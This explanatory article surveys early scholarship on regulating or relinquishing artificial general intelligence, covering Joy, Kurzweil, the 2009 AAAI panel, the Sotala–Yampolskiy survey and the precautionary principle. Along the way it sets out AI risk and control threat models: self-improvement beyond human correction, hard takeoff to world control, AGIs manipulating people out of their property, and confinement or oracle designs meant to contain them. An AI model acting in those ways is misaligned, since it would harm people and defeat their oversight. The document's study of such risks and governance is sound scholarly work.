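# Early surveys and legal scholarship on regulating or relinquishing AGI before 2015

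## What did regulating or relinquishing AGI mean before 2015?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that performs at or above human level across many domains, including ones new to it. Unlike a chess program, which does one job, an AGI would understand ordinary language and solve many kinds of problems. Between 2000 and 2014, when few computer scientists expected such a system soon, a small number of lawyers, economists, philosophers and researchers on AI risk asked whether governments should control the research that might lead to it, or humanity should give that research up. They took much of their vocabulary from older arguments about biological weapons, genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

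### The terms

The definition above follows *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field that first circulated in 2013. Kaj Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, and Roman Yampolskiy at the University of Louisville. They admitted that their sharp line between "narrow" AI and AGI was a simplification. Other writers used "strong AI" to mean much the same thing. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the law professor John McGinnis used the term for machines with the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving.

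In the survey, a catastrophic risk is one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and kill ten million people or more. An existential risk threatens human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who brought that term into use, also counted outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose most of what their future could have held. Humanity could recover from the loss of ten million lives, terrible as it would be, but not from extinction. A good deal of the later argument about caution and its drawbacks depends on that difference.

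Regulation means legal rules on how research or products may proceed. These range from a board supervising a project or limiting its funding to a state temporarily banning the work. Relinquishment means abandoning the development of a technology or the research that leads to it. The two overlap, since a permanent and complete ban would be both, and writers before 2015 used the words loosely. It helps to ask what each proposal would stop, who would stop it, and for how long.

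A third idea was to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others, rather than choose between going ahead and stopping. Bostrom called this differential technological progress, though it is more commonly called "differential technological development". For AI, it would mean making faster progress on safety than on capability. Sotala and Yampolskiy saw that this was hard to put into practice because nobody knew what to slow. Better computer networks, for example, might give a dangerous AGI more machines to reach, or they might be harder to attack. Some people wanted AGI work to wait until philosophers had settled the safety problems, while others wanted it to start at once, because primitive hardware would keep progress gradual.

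Safe AGI was often called "friendly AI", a term that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI-risk researcher, coined for AI that benefits humans and does not harm them. McGinnis suggested a weaker standard, under which the AI need only avoid harming people or limiting their freedom, whether through malevolence or stupidity.

The argument that AGI was dangerous applied even to a machine that did not hate people. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and continued existence, so a powerful system indifferent to human values might take what it needed without regard to human safety. It might also improve its own software, with each version designing a cleverer one, until people could no longer understand or correct it. Software is cheap to copy, so however much the first AGI cost, thousands or millions more could follow on ordinary hardware. Law entered the discussion because, as Sotala and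 Yampolskiy argued, making some AGIs safe is not enough. They argued that any workable proposal must also ensure that nearly all the others are safe, or prevent them from doing much harm.

### Joy's call for relinquishment

An exchange between Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on the future of technology, and Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, set the terms of the debate. In the autumn of 1998, Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book. Kurzweil had meant the book to be hopeful, but it alarmed Joy, and the magazine *Wired* printed his response in April 2000. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) asked scientists to give up certain lines of work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

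Joy's case started from the possibility that an engineered organism, a microscopic machine or a robot might make copies of itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also argued that the new technologies would not need the rare materials and closely guarded information that nuclear weapons had required, or the large-scale activity that chemical and biological programmes had tended to need. Knowledge alone might therefore put mass destruction within reach of a small group or a single person, a danger Joy called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

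He wrote briefly and rather confidently about intelligent machines. He expected computers to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 by about 2030, and thought an intelligent robot possible by then. He saw only a small step from one such robot to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. He borrowed the roboticist Hans Moravec's comparison with South America's marsupials, most of which died out within a few thousand years once better-adapted northern mammals could walk across the isthmus of Panama.

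Joy then considered the alternatives. He argued that emigration into space would abandon most people, and that the emigrants might carry the danger with them. He also rejected defensive shields. Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines, but Joy replied that nothing could stop such a system from attacking the biosphere itself. That left relinquishment, which he defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous, "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

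Joy thought relinquishment was feasible because the United States had already given up its biological weapons programme unilaterally, reasoning that such weapons take great effort to create but are easy for others to copy. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 extended the principle to other states. Joy recognised that the precedent was imperfect because those weapons were military, while companies were developing the new technologies for sale. Verification (checking that others comply) also becomes harder when forbidden work is difficult to tell from legitimate work. He wanted inspection on an unprecedented scale, both online and at physical sites, with new protection for trade secrets to make the openness acceptable. He expected strong resistance over privacy.

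Inspectors could not see everything, so Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a strict code of conduct, like the Hippocratic oath, and to report violations even at great personal sacrifice. He modelled this on an appeal by Hans Bethe, a senior physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, for all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction, and extended that duty to the new technologies. McGinnis criticised this oath ten years later.

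Joy's article discusses at length what robots might do to humanity but names no particular line of AI research that ought to end. A computer scientist who read it in 2000 and wanted to comply could not have known which project to drop.

### Kurzweil's reply

The article drew an enormous response; Kurzweil later cited a *New York Times* count of about ten thousand articles that discussed it. Some of the reaction was scornful. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, published on Extropy.org in May 2000, accused Joy of ignorance of earlier thinking about future technologies and called his ideas on relinquishment unrealistic. Kurzweil also rejected Joy's remedy, but he recalled in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that in public debates he usually ended up defending Joy against people who thought the dangers impossible.

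Kurzweil gave his full answer five years later in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he distinguished three levels of relinquishment by scope. At the most extreme level, a society would renounce technological progress altogether. Under broad relinquishment, it would give up whole fields, such as nanotechnology. Under fine-grained relinquishment, it would give up specified dangerous applications but continue general work.

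He argued against the broad version on the grounds that technologies depend on one another. Nanotechnology, he said, is where the general trend toward smaller devices leads, and many separate projects pursue it for different reasons. A government could not stop the field without stopping nearly all technical development, and only a worldwide totalitarian state could attempt that. He thought even that attempt would backfire, because the work would go underground to the least responsible people, while responsible researchers would lose the tools they needed to build defences. He also objected that relinquishment would leave disease untreated and prolong poverty.

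Kurzweil accepted fine-grained relinquishment. His main example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that researchers should not build devices able to replicate in the natural environment. He wanted exceptions for defensive nanomachines and space probes. He also described safety regulation as "essentially fine-grained relinquishment". In this sense, most people who later called for AGI regulation were calling for a kind of relinquishment.

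Joy and Kurzweil disagreed less than their reputations suggested. Joy told Kurzweil privately that readers had misunderstood him and that he had never intended broad relinquishment. He now gave modest examples, such as a ban on self-replicating nanotechnology and a rule against posting the gene sequences of pathogens on the internet, and he hoped that scientists would adopt such rules voluntarily. By then he was a venture capitalist with investments in nanotechnology. But his original article is harder to read as a plea for light rules than his later account suggests, because it contains the phrase about limiting the pursuit of knowledge and describes an inspection regime of unprecedented scale.

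Kurzweil's own scheme did not work for AGI. One of his favourite safeguards for nanotechnology was the "broadcast architecture", in which a device cannot copy itself until it fetches the instructions from a secure central server. If this works, it is because the device is too simple to find a way round it. Kurzweil held that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control", so no such barrier would hold a strong AI. He thought proposals for friendly AI were useful for discussion, but in 2005 he saw no strategy that could guarantee an AI with human values. He instead proposed an indirect approach, which he conceded sounded vague. He argued that machine intelligence would grow up inside human society and reflect it, so people should foster tolerance, liberty and respect for knowledge in that society now.

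Fine-grained relinquishment was vague and gave no rule for AGI, the central case. It requires an identifiable dangerous application, such as a self-replicating nanomachine, that people can give up while keeping the rest of the technology. AGI fits that description badly because its generality makes it both dangerous and useful, and in 2005 nobody could say which research would produce it.

### A small literature and an unworried profession

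After Joy and Kurzweil, the discussion continued in scattered places. Sotala and Yampolskiy compiled a bibliography of more than three hundred items on all aspects of AGI risk, which includes journal articles and books as well as institute reports, blog posts and papers posted only on their authors' websites. Few of these works dealt with law at any length. McGinnis remarked in a footnote that AI had "not bulked large in legal scholarship", and the one article he singled out there was Lawrence Solum's 1992 discussion of whether an AI could serve as a trustee.

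The authors also disagreed with the general opinion among people who built AI. Kurzweil expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human in conversation, and that a "singularity" of runaway technological change would come around 2045, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. McGinnis thought computer hardware would probably match the brain between 2025 and 2030, and almost certainly by mid-century, but he claimed only that human-level software was plausible. Gordon Moore, whose observation about the growth of computer chips underlay many such forecasts, was among the scientists who thought AGI was remote.

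The best record of what AI researchers thought comes from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Its president, Eric Horvitz, convened the panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the members, who included Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. One group studied long-term outcomes and the control of AI, another studied shorter-term problems, and a third studied ethics and law. AAAI asked the panel to consider guidelines for research, and policies that might constrain the behaviour of autonomous systems.

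The AAAI panel saw little need to regulate or relinquish AGI. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The long-term group recommended telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. It also wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". The legal group discussed questions such as who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake.

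The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975, during a moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, to decide how the work could continue safely. The chairs chose the place partly for that association, but explained that the comparison failed because the biologists had faced urgent and fast-moving developments, while AI researchers openly called the pace of their own field somewhat disappointing.

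This is good evidence of what prominent researchers were willing to endorse publicly, but the chairs were summarising a mood among about two dozen invited people and gave no vote, probabilities or dates. Sotala and Yampolskiy nevertheless cited it to support their claim that mainstream academic opinion did not consider AGI a serious threat, and they inferred that regulation was unlikely in the near future. Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, recalled that warnings from outside the field had seemed alarmist in 2008–09, but that within about five years a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, chiefly because machine perception had started to work. Horvitz (2014) explained in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that the study of that name grew out of the panel.

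### The main texts in order

- 2000: Joy, *Why the future doesn’t need us*, calls for relinquishment and a scientists' oath.
- 2002: Nick Bostrom, *Existential Risks*, defines the term and proposes differential technological development.
- 2004: Richard Posner, *Catastrophe*, proposes a federal board with power to forbid research that is too dangerous.
- 2005: Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near*, defends fine-grained relinquishment and doubts that it can contain strong AI.
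- 2007: James Hughes, *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, favours state agencies and international cooperation.
- 2009: Horvitz and Selman, the AAAI panel's interim report, finds little cause for alarm.
- 2009: Carl Shulman, *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions*, asks when states might cooperate to control AGI.
- 2010: McGinnis, *Accelerating AI*, rejects prohibition and heavy regulation in favour of public money for friendly AI.
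- 2012: James Miller, *Singularity Rising*, describes an AGI arms race among states and companies.
- 2012: Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, propose review boards for AGI research.
- 2013: Grant Wilson, *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, drafts the outline of a treaty.
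- 2013: Sotala and Yampolskiy, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, survey the proposals; the journal version appeared in December 2014, in a volume dated 2015.
- 2014: Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, comes out too late for the survey to take into account.

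## Which responses did the 2013 survey list, and how did it judge them?

Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser (2012), in a draft of *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, tried to collect the proposals for dealing with dangerous AGI, which were scattered across journals, blogs and self-published papers. They had met nobody who was familiar with every proposal, and they had not known them all themselves. In November 2012 they put the draft online for a week of public comment. They told readers that their remarks on the proposals roughly reflected the point of view of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

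They hoped to place the survey in a book, but MIRI judged the 60-page text too long for a journal and published it in 2013 as a technical report, with more than 250 references and two authors instead of three. Sotala, who did most of the writing, called it the first comprehensive survey of the field. He thought it covered every major kind of proposal, if not every example. The later journal version was an invited comment in *Physica Scripta*, a journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences.

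Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted the proposals by where the protection would come from. Societal proposals concern what governments, researchers and the public should do. External constraints limit an AGI from outside, such as by running it on an isolated machine, which they called confinement. Internal constraints are part of the AGI's design. Examples include an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions, and value learning, in which a system works out what people value instead of following a list its programmers wrote.

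The survey concluded that confinement and oracles could help a cautious group but would not stop anyone else from building an unsafe AGI. A solution for the whole world therefore depended heavily on the societal proposals, which the survey divided into five groups: do nothing, integrate AGIs with society, regulate research, enhance human capabilities, and relinquish the technology.

### Doing nothing

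Several well-known thinkers saw no need to act, for various reasons. The cognitive scientists Douglas Hofstadter and Steven Pinker thought AGI was remote. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that ethical concern is too scarce to use on unlikely futures, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett called worry about AGI an "imprudent pastime" because it distracts from nearer threats. Others expected AGI but saw no special danger. The physicist David Deutsch argued that human minds are already universal reasoners, so computers could at best speed up the testing of theories. A few writers went further, including the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who suggested that the survival of one planet's inhabitants is irrelevant on a cosmic scale and that it might be better if more intelligent machines replaced them.

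Sotala and Yampolskiy answered Deutsch by arguing that an AGI could be dangerous even if people could understand how it reasoned. It could copy itself, coordinate closely with the copies, and think twice as fast as any human opponent, which would be enough to win when time was short. They replied to de Garis, following Bostrom, that very intelligent successors might not be conscious and might have no use for friendship, humour or art.

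They then argued that anyone who ignores AGI risk completely must be confident of at least one of four things:

- AGI lies very far in the future.
- AGI would bring no major risk even if someone built it.
- Almost no useful work on the problem is possible yet.
- It would not matter if AGIs destroyed humanity.

They rejected all four. Experts disagreed so widely about when AGI would arrive that their expertise seemed to add little, and if experts could not predict it, probably nobody could, so nobody could be confident that it was either far away or near. As reasons to consider AGI dangerous, they cited the power it might gain and the difficulty of writing human values into a machine. They thought useful work was already possible, because early research might show that whole classes of design were unsafe before anyone had invested much in them. They also thought that much about present-day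 humanity was worth keeping.

This reasoning is a little too quick. A person can be fairly sure that at least one of several claims is true without being sure of any of them. Suppose someone gives each of the first three claims an even chance and treats them as independent. The chance that at least one is true is then 87.5 per cent, which gives inaction some support. The case against inaction rests on the remaining 12.5 per cent, which is a very large probability for a disaster on this scale. So the argument needs a premise about how small a risk deserves attention.

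The four propositions also omit cost, although the survey had allowed a few pages earlier that doing nothing might be reasonable if the available proposals were too expensive. Cost is close to what troubled Nordmann. Someone could believe that AGI is plausible, dangerous and open to useful work, and still think that the money and attention would do more good elsewhere.

The survey used a comparison with asteroids to argue that the risk from AGI was at the very least worth studying. Many models predict an impact that threatens civilisation every 500,000 years or more, though some allow for one every 100,000 years. Even the higher rate means a chance of just under 0.1 per cent in a century (0.02 per cent at the lower one), and people generally accept that preventing impacts is worth studying. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought AGI within a century considerably more likely than that, with a reasonable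 chance of a "hard takeoff" afterwards, in which an AGI gains effective control of the world within a few years.

The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is flawed because an impact of that size is itself a catastrophe, while the arrival of AGI is only a step towards a possible one. The right figure to compare with 0.1 per cent is the chance that AGI arrives multiplied by the chance that it then leads to catastrophe. If AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving within the century, the two risks are equal when its chance of then leading to catastrophe is 0.2 per cent. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving, that figure rises to 1 per cent. Most people who take AGI seriously would probably accept a chance at least that high, so the conclusion still holds.

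The argument still holds, but with weaker support than the asteroid case. Astronomers can at least estimate how often impacts occur, while for AGI there was only expert judgement, which the survey considered unreliable. The comparison also supports only research, not restrictions, because paying a few people to look for asteroids costs little and forbids nothing.

### Integration, regulation and enhancement

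The best-known plan for living alongside AGIs came from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. He thought people should worry less about what AGIs want than about whether they obey the law. If an AGI respects people's property and can get what it wants only through trades that both sides accept, its tastes hardly matter to the people it trades with. Hanson compared preparing to live among vastly superior machines to choosing a country to retire in, since a retired person has few skills to sell and mostly needs neighbours who will not rob him. James Miller, also an economist, described a bargain in which people would keep a small fraction of the world's wealth and leave the AGIs the rest. Young workers could in principle band together and seize old people's savings, but they let old people keep their money.

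Hanson's view met resistance among people who worked on AI risk. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, granted that people with very different tastes can live together under shared laws. But a machine that wanted people to flourish would, in principle, do far more for them than one that only traded with them. That is true of the best outcome, but Hanson's proposal has its appeal when nobody knows how to build such a machine, since obeying the law requires less of a machine than wanting people to flourish.

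Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that the bargain would hold, citing an example from the economic historian Gregory Clark. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine had taken over much of their work. The horses could have kept their jobs at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have covered their feed. The example is a good answer to the claim that gains from trade will always give AGIs a reason to keep human workers. It is a weaker objection to Hanson, because his retired humans, unlike the horses, would own property and could live on it without a wage.

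Their other objections apply to him more directly. AGIs that understood people well enough could talk them into a series of legal trades that left them with almost nothing, or sell them addictive substances. If AGIs became much stronger than any human court, they would respect property only as long as they chose to. Other AGIs would have to enforce property rights, and those AGIs would need to have the right values. The arrangement also needs time to develop, so a hard takeoff would prevent it.

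The survey concludes that researchers should concentrate on safe design first. Integrating AGIs into society cannot work unless they are safe, whereas a safe enough design might turn out well even if society had made no preparations. This still leaves some room for law. The survey cites Anders Sandberg, who thought that legal and economic controls would be inadequate alone but would make a mixture of measures more robust.

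The survey's "regulate research" category covered varied proposals, including Hughes's state agencies, review boards for research projects, Wilson's treaty, and McGinnis's call for public funding instead of regulation. It also included a proposal by Shane Legg, an AI researcher, for an organisation that would fund safe-AGI teams as a venture capitalist funds companies, cutting off those that made no significant progress. Carl Shulman suggested that machine inspectors might help with treaties. A government could give such an inspector unlimited access to its secrets if the machine could report only violations. This would ease an old problem in arms control, but only after someone had built a machine that both sides could trust.

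Regulation was difficult mainly because it had to be global. One country outside the agreement might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the first to build AGI could gain so much that restraint by some would tempt others to hurry. Researchers who thought the rules pointless might comply with them literally while ignoring their purpose. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who favoured open-source development, doubted that governments would act before an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the prospect of AGI obvious to everyone. They feared that by then building a full AGI might take less time than negotiating a treaty.

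Despite these objections, Sotala and Yampolskiy described themselves as "generally supportive of regulation", though they left open what form it should take. They argued that states had successfully brought many technologies under international regulation, and that an arms race to build AGI seemed one of the worst possible outcomes. They did not name the technologies at that point.

Supporters of enhancement wanted to raise people's abilities instead of holding machines back. The most ambitious version was mind uploading, in which the information in a person's brain would be transferred to a computer, which would then run a copy of the mind. Hans Moravec proposed this as a way for people to keep up with AGIs, though he expected uploading to arrive later than AGI. He also thought an uploaded mind could stay competitive only by becoming radically unlike a human one. Others proposed connecting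 brains directly to computers. De Garis objected that the electronic part of such a hybrid would soon dwarf the biological part, leaving a mind that hardly differed from a pure AGI.

It was also unclear whether uploading would come soon enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that it is easier to learn the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747 than to enlarge a living bird until it can carry passengers. By contrast, Sotala and Yampolskiy suggested that a person who knows no architecture but wants a sturdy house may do better to copy an existing one. Neither analogy settles the question, which depends on how much of the brain one must understand to copy it.

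Another concern was that uploads might, over time, lose values that people now think essential. Hanson expected employers to copy the best workers, so that minds that did not object to being copied, or even to being deleted while another copy survived, would become the most common. On the other hand, an uploaded research team could run much faster than everyone else, which would give it extra time to work out how to make AGI safe. The team would need to be exceptionally trustworthy, because it would also hold great power. The survey judged uploading to be the most promising form of enhancement and one that might provide extra time, though AGIs would probably outpace uploads eventually.

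### Relinquishment and the uneven verdicts

Relinquishment may be the oldest response. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler called for a war to the death against machines, which he feared would otherwise destroy humanity. Yueh-Hsuan Weng and colleagues later considered banning AGI, either permanently or until society had found a way to reconcile human values with those of robots. Bill McKibben, an environmental writer concerned mainly with genetic engineering, thought AGI research should stop. He cited historical examples of restraint, such as Japan's abandonment of firearms in the 1600s and Western countries' more recent decisions to give up the pesticide DDT. Other proposals targeted computer hardware.

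Sotala and Yampolskiy were not persuaded. They pointed out that Japan later fought in the Second World War, and that DDT had reasonable substitutes, which AGI probably would not have. They also cited Hughes's argument that a ban just moves the work to other countries. They concluded that relinquishment had many of the same problems as regulation, but to a greater extent. They knew of no general, multi-use technology similar to AGI that the world had successfully and permanently given up, and saw no theoretical reason to expect success in future. They therefore did not consider relinquishment viable.

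By contrast, the survey lists regulation among the most promising approaches for the medium term, even though regulation shares many problems with relinquishment. It also lists merging with machines, confinement, Oracle AI and "motivational weaknesses", which are features of an AGI's goals that make it easier to control.

Part of the gap comes from an uneven use of history. To support regulation, it was enough that states had regulated many technologies. To support relinquishment, a precedent had to involve a general technology with many uses that resembled AGI, and it had to last forever. Regulation would fare badly under this stricter test, since the survey names no general-purpose technology resembling AGI that the whole world has regulated effectively. Relinquishment would do rather better under the looser test, because states did renounce biological weapons by treaty. Hughes's reply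 that no country gave up peaceful biotechnology shows only that the renunciation was narrow.

The argument about an arms race also gives no reason to prefer a system of review to a ban, or a ban to a system of review. If a race would be among the worst outcomes, any measure that prevents one is desirable for that reason, and an effective ban would prevent one as well as effective review would. But how bad a race would be does not show that either measure can work.

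The overlap between regulation and relinquishment also makes the survey's verdict on temporary bans unclear. The review boards in the regulation family could impose complete bans, and Wilson's treaty would have required states to prohibit some research temporarily. In the relinquishment family, Weng and colleagues allowed for a ban that would end once society was ready. A ten-year halt to AGI research could therefore fall under either heading, and the survey gives opposite verdicts on the two. If the case against relinquishment depends on the phrase "for good", it applies only to permanent bans.

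The asymmetry between regulation and a ban can be better defended, partly on the survey's own view that research into safe AGI is the primary solution. Regulation can support that research by giving it more time and directing effort towards safety, and it may lapse when the work is done. A permanent ban must hold indefinitely against governments and companies that know more each year about how to break it. It also requires people to give up all the benefits of AGI, which makes cheating more attractive. Regulation that only half succeeds may still be worth having if it makes some projects more careful, whereas a half-successful ban stops only those who obey.

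The survey's own assumptions weaken this defence. It held that nearly all AGIs would have to be safe, and that a single uncooperative country might be enough to cause disaster. If so, partial success is worth much less, whether through regulation or a ban. Partial success might lower the odds that the first AGI is dangerous, but it cannot be enough on its own.

The reasons Sotala and Yampolskiy gave, if strengthened somewhat, justify ranking permanent relinquishment below regulation, but not calling regulation promising while dismissing relinquishment as a class. They also provide almost no grounds for rejecting a temporary halt. In the survey's conclusion, Sotala and Yampolskiy narrowed the gap between the two options by conceding that practical obstacles might make regulation infeasible too, and that the difficulty of verifying treaties could lead to unstoppable arms races.

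### Later maps of the field

Sotala and Yampolskiy gave their judgments in short comments, labeled "our view", at the end of each group of proposals. They did not score the proposals against common criteria or estimate how likely any of them was to succeed, and they said they had no final answers. Yampolskiy had co-written the proposal for review boards and had tried to formalize confinement, so he was partly judging his own ideas. The survey is strong evidence of which proposals existed and which objections people had raised by 2013. Its statement that most writers rejected broad relinquishment describes a small literature and is not based on a count.

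Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* later divided all proposals differently, into local solutions, which make one AI safe, and global solutions, which ensure that no AI on Earth is dangerous. Most of the survey's proposals are local by this definition, including nearly all of those under external and internal constraints. A local solution can become global if something such as an international agreement spreads it, or if the first AI to use it becomes powerful enough to prevent rivals.

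They sorted the global solutions by how many advanced AIs would exist: none, because the world has banned or otherwise prevented them; one, which stops others from appearing; or many, which police each other. In the remaining group, people become part of the AI through enhancement or some other kind of merger. This scheme directly addresses the survey's point that making some AGIs safe is not enough, a point that had been less prominent in the division into societal, external and internal measures.

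Turchin and Denkenberger also put regulation and relinquishment together. Their heading "No AI" covers international bans, rules against self-improving systems and a United Nations inspectorate for AI. They were pessimistic about the whole group because such measures need a strong global authority, and none existed. They considered relinquishment improbable and of almost purely theoretical interest, and thought an inspectorate would have to be so powerful that it would amount to a world government. They thought that only a spectacular accident might change this, and imagined an AI with some ability to learn crashing a thousand hijacked aeroplanes into nuclear plants. Under their scheme, the survey's favourable verdict on regulation would need an account of who would enforce the rules, which the survey did not give.

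By 2018, technical work on the subject had grown much faster than political work. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, organised most of their material around problems in the design of AGI, such as how to specify the right goals and how to build a system that lets people correct it ("corrigibility"). Policy took up about three of some twenty pages, and relinquishment had no heading. They reported that writers still disagreed over regulation, with some calling for a global regulator and others fearing the loss of AI's benefits.

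Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, took a position in that dispute that recalls the survey's warning about researchers who obey only the letter of the law. He argued that rules imposed from outside might backfire by making AI researchers look for ways around them. He preferred measures that would make researchers want to build safe systems, such as new professional norms, perhaps combined with some regulation. Everitt and colleagues wrote that public policy on AGI arguably did not exist. States had policies on AI in general, mostly research funding and early consultations on ethics and law, and several states had begun to talk of a race.

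## Should an unproven danger be enough to restrict a technology?

The survey's case against ignoring AGI depended on a rule for how small or uncertain a danger can be and still deserve a response. Environmental lawyers already had several such rules, known together as the precautionary principle. The principle first appeared in Sweden and West Germany in the late 1960s, and by 2003 at least fourteen international documents contained some version of it. The versions differ so much that one would barely have restricted AGI research and another would have ended it.

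### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under this principle, a state facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, found it compatible with cost-benefit analysis, in which an official weighs the gains and losses of each policy by their probability. He thought the main purpose of Principle 15 was to stop people from counting only the risks that science had fully established.

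If a government had applied the same rule to AGI in 2005, it could not have rejected a cheap safety research programme merely because nobody had shown AGI to be dangerous. It could still have rejected the programme as poor value, and the rule would not have required it to stop any AGI project.

The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), which came out of a meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists in Racine, Wisconsin, is the usual example of a strong version. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes the activity.

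How much this would demand of an AGI project depends on what counts as proof. Clarke pointed out that the Wingspread rule is weak if proponents need only present evidence that the benefits exceed the costs, but strong if they must show that the activity carries no risk of serious harm. No AGI team could have met the stronger standard, because it would have had to predict the behaviour of a machine that nobody knew how to build. A European conference called Seas at Risk had adopted a clearly strong rule in 1994: if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety is sufficient to stop the activity. That amounts to a ban on research whose danger is unknown. *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, similarly concluded that a strict form of the principle would clearly prohibit research on self-replicating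 nanomachines, because scientists could not say whether the danger was even theoretically possible.

### The paralysis objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the strong principle gives no guidance. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he called it incoherent and potentially paralysing, since there are risks on every side of a decision. If a possible harm is enough to forbid an action, and doing nothing may also cause harm, then the principle forbids acting, doing nothing, and every measure in between. He had already set out the argument at length in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003).

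With new medicines, for example, the strong principle forbids both releasing a drug and withholding it. Long testing may keep a harmful drug off the market, but if the drug works, patients die who could have lived. The philosopher Neil Manson had described a slightly different problem in 2002, in which the precaution itself causes new harm. In his example, deep cuts in American carbon emissions might cause a depression, then chaos, and eventually a dictatorship. This is far-fetched, but the strong principle applies however unlikely the harm is.

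Clarke thought people overlook the contradiction because they apply the principle to one proposed action at a time and never to the alternative. Sunstein offered psychological reasons. People mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, believe that nature is kind, and neglect both probabilities and the side effects of regulation. They also judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, which is why air travel worries them more than heat waves do. Since nobody could remember an AGI disaster, this last habit might as easily have led people to underrate the danger of AGI as to overrate it.

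Sunstein accepted that even a low risk can justify regulation, much as a small chance of fire justifies buying insurance. He cited a collection of cases, including asbestos, in which governments had acted too slowly, and he later proposed a narrower principle for catastrophic harms. His objection defeats any rule that forbids an action merely because it might cause harm, but it does not apply to the Rio version, because that version forbids nothing.

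### Replies from the defenders

Defenders of the precautionary principle complained that critics had attacked an oversimplified version of it. Stirling (2016), a professor of science policy at the University of Sussex, wrote that even academic critics often paid "scant attention" to the form precaution takes in a given setting. Sunstein's 2003 article, for example, quotes the Wingspread statement's sentences on precautionary measures and the burden of proof, but not its later requirement to examine "the full range of alternatives, including no action". That requirement calls for the comparison that Clarke found missing from standard versions of the principle, although the statement gives no rule for choosing between the alternatives.

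A more constructive reply was to make the rule adjustable. A precautionary rule has to specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence of it is needed, and what remedy should follow. If the rule requires some evidence, it doesn't apply to Manson's dictatorship, which nobody has any reason to expect. If the remedy must be proportionate, a slight suspicion need not lead to a ban. A Swiss expert report on nanoparticles, EKAH (2007), took this approach. It recommended prohibiting some uses and reducing exposure in others, partly according to whether the particles were free or bound into a material. All the measures were temporary, and regulators were to revise them as research advanced.

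A rule that requires a threshold of evidence before restricting a technology avoids paralysis, but its effect depends on where the threshold is set. Writing about AI in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argued that the threshold should depend on the stakes, because the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In 2005 the evidence for an AGI catastrophe consisted of arguments about goals and self-improvement, with no experiments behind them. A threshold that required experimental findings would therefore have excluded AGI, while one that accepted a plausible argument would have covered AGI along with many other speculative dangers.

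Stephen Gardiner tried to say when extreme caution is reasonable. He used the maximin rule, which tells people to compare the worst outcome of each option and pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule is comparative, so it always recommends something. It can also give silly advice. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone who must choose between a dull, badly paid job in New York and a far better one in Chicago, and who turns down Chicago because the plane might crash. Gardiner therefore confined maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

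- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could end in something unacceptable.
- The feared outcomes are realistic.

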